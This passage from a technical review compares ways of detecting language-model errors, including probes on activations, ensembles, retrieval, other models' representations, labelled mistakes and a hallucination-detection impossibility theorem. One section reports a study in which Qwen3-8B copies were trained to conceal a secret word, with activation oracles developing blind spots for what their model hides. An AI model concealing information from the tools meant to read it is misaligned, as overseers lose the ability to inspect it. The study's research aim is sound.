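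Choosing questions where the models disagree also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, any sign that Gemma will succeed is a sign that Llama will fail, so a probe that relies on Gemma's signal does worse than chance. This may widen the gap on factual questions. It also makes the mathematics result stronger evidence against privileged access, because a model's own activations gave no advantage even though the selection favoured them.

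The difference between subjects makes sense because whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends largely on the problem. In the factual tests, the advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which fits the recall of stored facts.

### Unfamiliar to the detector or to the model

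These results mostly cover familiar inputs. Ashuach and colleagues tested their probes on questions from the same datasets used to train them, and Song and colleagues used ordinary English sentences. Neither group tested whether inside access helps on inputs unlike the model's training data.

Other studies used inputs that were new to the detector but not necessarily to the model. Binder and colleagues held out six datasets, but these contained familiar material such as number sequences, and the questions covered the same properties as in training. Self-prediction training did not consistently improve performance on tasks further from the training examples, such as coordinating with a copy of the same model. *Would this change your answer?* found that training also helped on prompts from a different source, but for those prompts it compared trained models with untrained ones, not inside access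 with outside access.

Xiao and colleagues found that their shared predictor transferred well to models it hadn't trained on, but less well to new datasets. After they recalibrated it with 5% of a new dataset, it matched the accuracy and calibration of a predictor trained on that dataset. Outside records therefore have the same limitation as probes, whose accuracy often falls on new tasks.

### A reader that misses its model's secret

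The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes less direct evidence for privileged access. Researchers can fine-tune a language model to explain another model's activations, and this usually works better if the explainer starts as a copy of that other model. But training an explainer on a model can also give it a blind spot for what that model conceals.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They then trained activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and asked them for the word:

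| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for copies trained only on the word game, which cooperated with the user. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the word.

The gap between 71% and 35% shows that an oracle can become worse at reading the concept its model hides. It only weakly supports the broader claim that an oracle inherits the blind spots of the model it reads. The study used five words and one base model, the researchers had deliberately trained the models to withhold the word, and they did not test errors on unfamiliar inputs. The paper also describes the oracles inconsistently, once as copies of the model they read and once as adapters for the original Qwen3-8B that differ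 only in their training activations. If the second description is right, the oracles learned the blind spot from those activations and did not inherit it from the weights of the model they read.

### Disagreement between separately trained networks

An ensemble adds outside information by comparing several networks. Usually the networks have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. Where the data don't determine the answer, they may extrapolate differently, so disagreement among them is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

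Suppose five lesion classifiers are each wrong on 10% of images. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only 1 image in 100,000, and disagreement would reveal almost every error. Now suppose 4% of images belong to a blind spot that all five share, while their other errors are independent. All five then agree on the wrong answer for about 4% of images. Adding more networks doesn't reduce this figure.

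Networks trained on the same data can easily make the same errors. Five networks trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats may all learn to tell the animals apart by colour, and would then agree that a white dog is a cat. In Wu and colleagues' tests on celebrity photographs, an ensemble was barely better than chance at detecting an attribute missing from the training data.

On shifted images, ensembles still tend to do better than single networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary, heavily corrupted and unfamiliar images. Ensembles of separately trained networks had the best accuracy and calibration and were best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Monte Carlo dropout, which uses only inside information, also improved on a single network, but by less. BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that uses fewer resources and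 whose members share most of their weights, behaved much like a single network.

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) gives figures for ImageNet photographs with five levels of corruption. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, added up over the classes. A uniform guess over 1,000 classes would score almost exactly 1, and lower is better:

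| Corruption level | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, ensemble | Brier score, single network | Brier score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 73.1% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 56.6% | 60.4% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 32.0% | 36.0% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The ensemble was more accurate than the single network at every level of shift, and by slightly more on the worst images. But its accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points between levels 1 and 5, compared with 38 for the single network.

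The advantage isn't universal. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested models on tabular data with unusually extreme values. Ensembles and single networks predicted equally well on two of the three datasets. On the third, the Adult census dataset, BatchEnsemble did best, though it had resembled a single network on CIFAR-10.

### Retrieved documents and other models' representations

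Retrieval gives a model memory beyond its weights, so a detector that uses retrieval can do better than the memory theorem allows for the weights alone. For example, a program that checks birthdays against a register can reject every wrong birthday for the people listed.

If a name is missing from the register, the claimed date has no support there but could still be right. Errors also remain if the register is wrong or the search finds another person with the same name. A language model that reads the entry may still answer from its weights.

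Records of past errors can serve as documents too. Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five past answers most similar to a new one and added them to the prompt, each marked right or wrong. This raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 when Qwen3-32B judged Gemma3-27B's answers. When Gemma judged its own answers, the AUROC apparently fell slightly, from 0.738 to 0.726. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such records help larger models, but Gemma is nearly as large as Qwen3-32B, so size may not fully explain the difference.

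Another model's representation can supply distinctions the first model discarded, as DINOv2's did for narrow medical classifiers. An outside model can also simply be better. In the tests by Ashuach and colleagues, Gemma's activations were usually the best outside source for predicting other models' errors. The benefit depends on how the models differ. Two models that learned the same false claim from the web may both treat it as fact.

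### What labelled mistakes make possible

Correct examples may never be enough to detect false statements, however many there are. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove this in an idealised setting:

- There is a countable list of possible worlds. Each world is a set of true statements, and one of them, K, is the real one.
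- A language model can produce a set of statements, G. It hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.
- The detector receives the true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the listed worlds.
- After each statement, it decides whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its decisions are correct from some point on, whatever the world, the model and the order.

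They first prove that a successful detector exists exactly when the real world can be identified from true statements alone. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible if and only if each world has a finite set of true statements that are not all true in any smaller world contained in it.

This can fail, for example, when the statements are about a lamp that either works every day forever or burns out after some day n. The detector receives a list of true statements of the form "the lamp worked on day 5", and the language model outputs such a statement for every day. Suppose the list has so far only repeated days 1 to 100. If the lamp burned out after day 100, the model is hallucinating, so the detector must eventually flag it. Day 101 can then appear in the list, followed by more repeats until the detector flags the model again, and so on. If this continues forever, the list covers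 every day, so the lamp never burns out and the detector has wrongly flagged the model infinitely many times.

(The paper's own example doesn't show this. In it, each world consists of the multiples of one number, and the paper claims that detection is impossible. But the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually gives the right world.)

In the second theorem, the detector now receives every possible statement, each labelled true or false, and can detect hallucinations for every countable list of worlds. It reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model can produce, so it never flags a model that doesn't hallucinate. If a model does hallucinate, one of its false statements eventually appears among the labelled statements. In the lamp example, that statement might be "the lamp worked on day 101".

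Activations wouldn't help in the lamp example. The network could have the same weights whether or not the lamp burns out, so its activations can't show which happens. Labels can distinguish the two cases because they come from outside the network.

The positive theorem is weaker than it seems, because it sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs, and the detector judges the model as a whole rather than each answer. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open what happens if some labels are wrong. This matters in practice because *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that automated labels agreed with a human annotator much less than two humans agreed with each other. Labelling methods that require strict agreement with a reference text mostly erred by marking correct answers as hallucinations.

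Such errors also distort the evaluation of detectors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and an automatic labeller marks those 20 and 8 of the right answers as wrong. A detector that perfectly separates right from wrong answers would have a measured AUROC of only 0.86. A detector trained on these labels might also learn the labeller's mistakes.

### Costs and remaining failures

Each kind of outside information has its own costs and misses different errors:

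| Outside information | Main cost | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Training and running every member | Errors that all members share |
| Retrieved documents | Maintaining a collection and searching it for each question | Errors about facts that the collection lacks or has wrong |
| Another model's representation | Running a second model on each input | Errors that neither model's representation reveals |
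| Labelled mistakes | Having people or another model check answers | Kinds of error missing from the labels, or labelled wrongly |

An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the computation of one, both in training and for every input. Larger ensembles may not be worth the extra computation. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of sleep recordings, found that the average score on validation data improved with the number of networks, but the gains diminished beyond about ten. A small probe trained on labels needs almost no computation to run, but the labels are expensive to collect and need updating when the inputs change.
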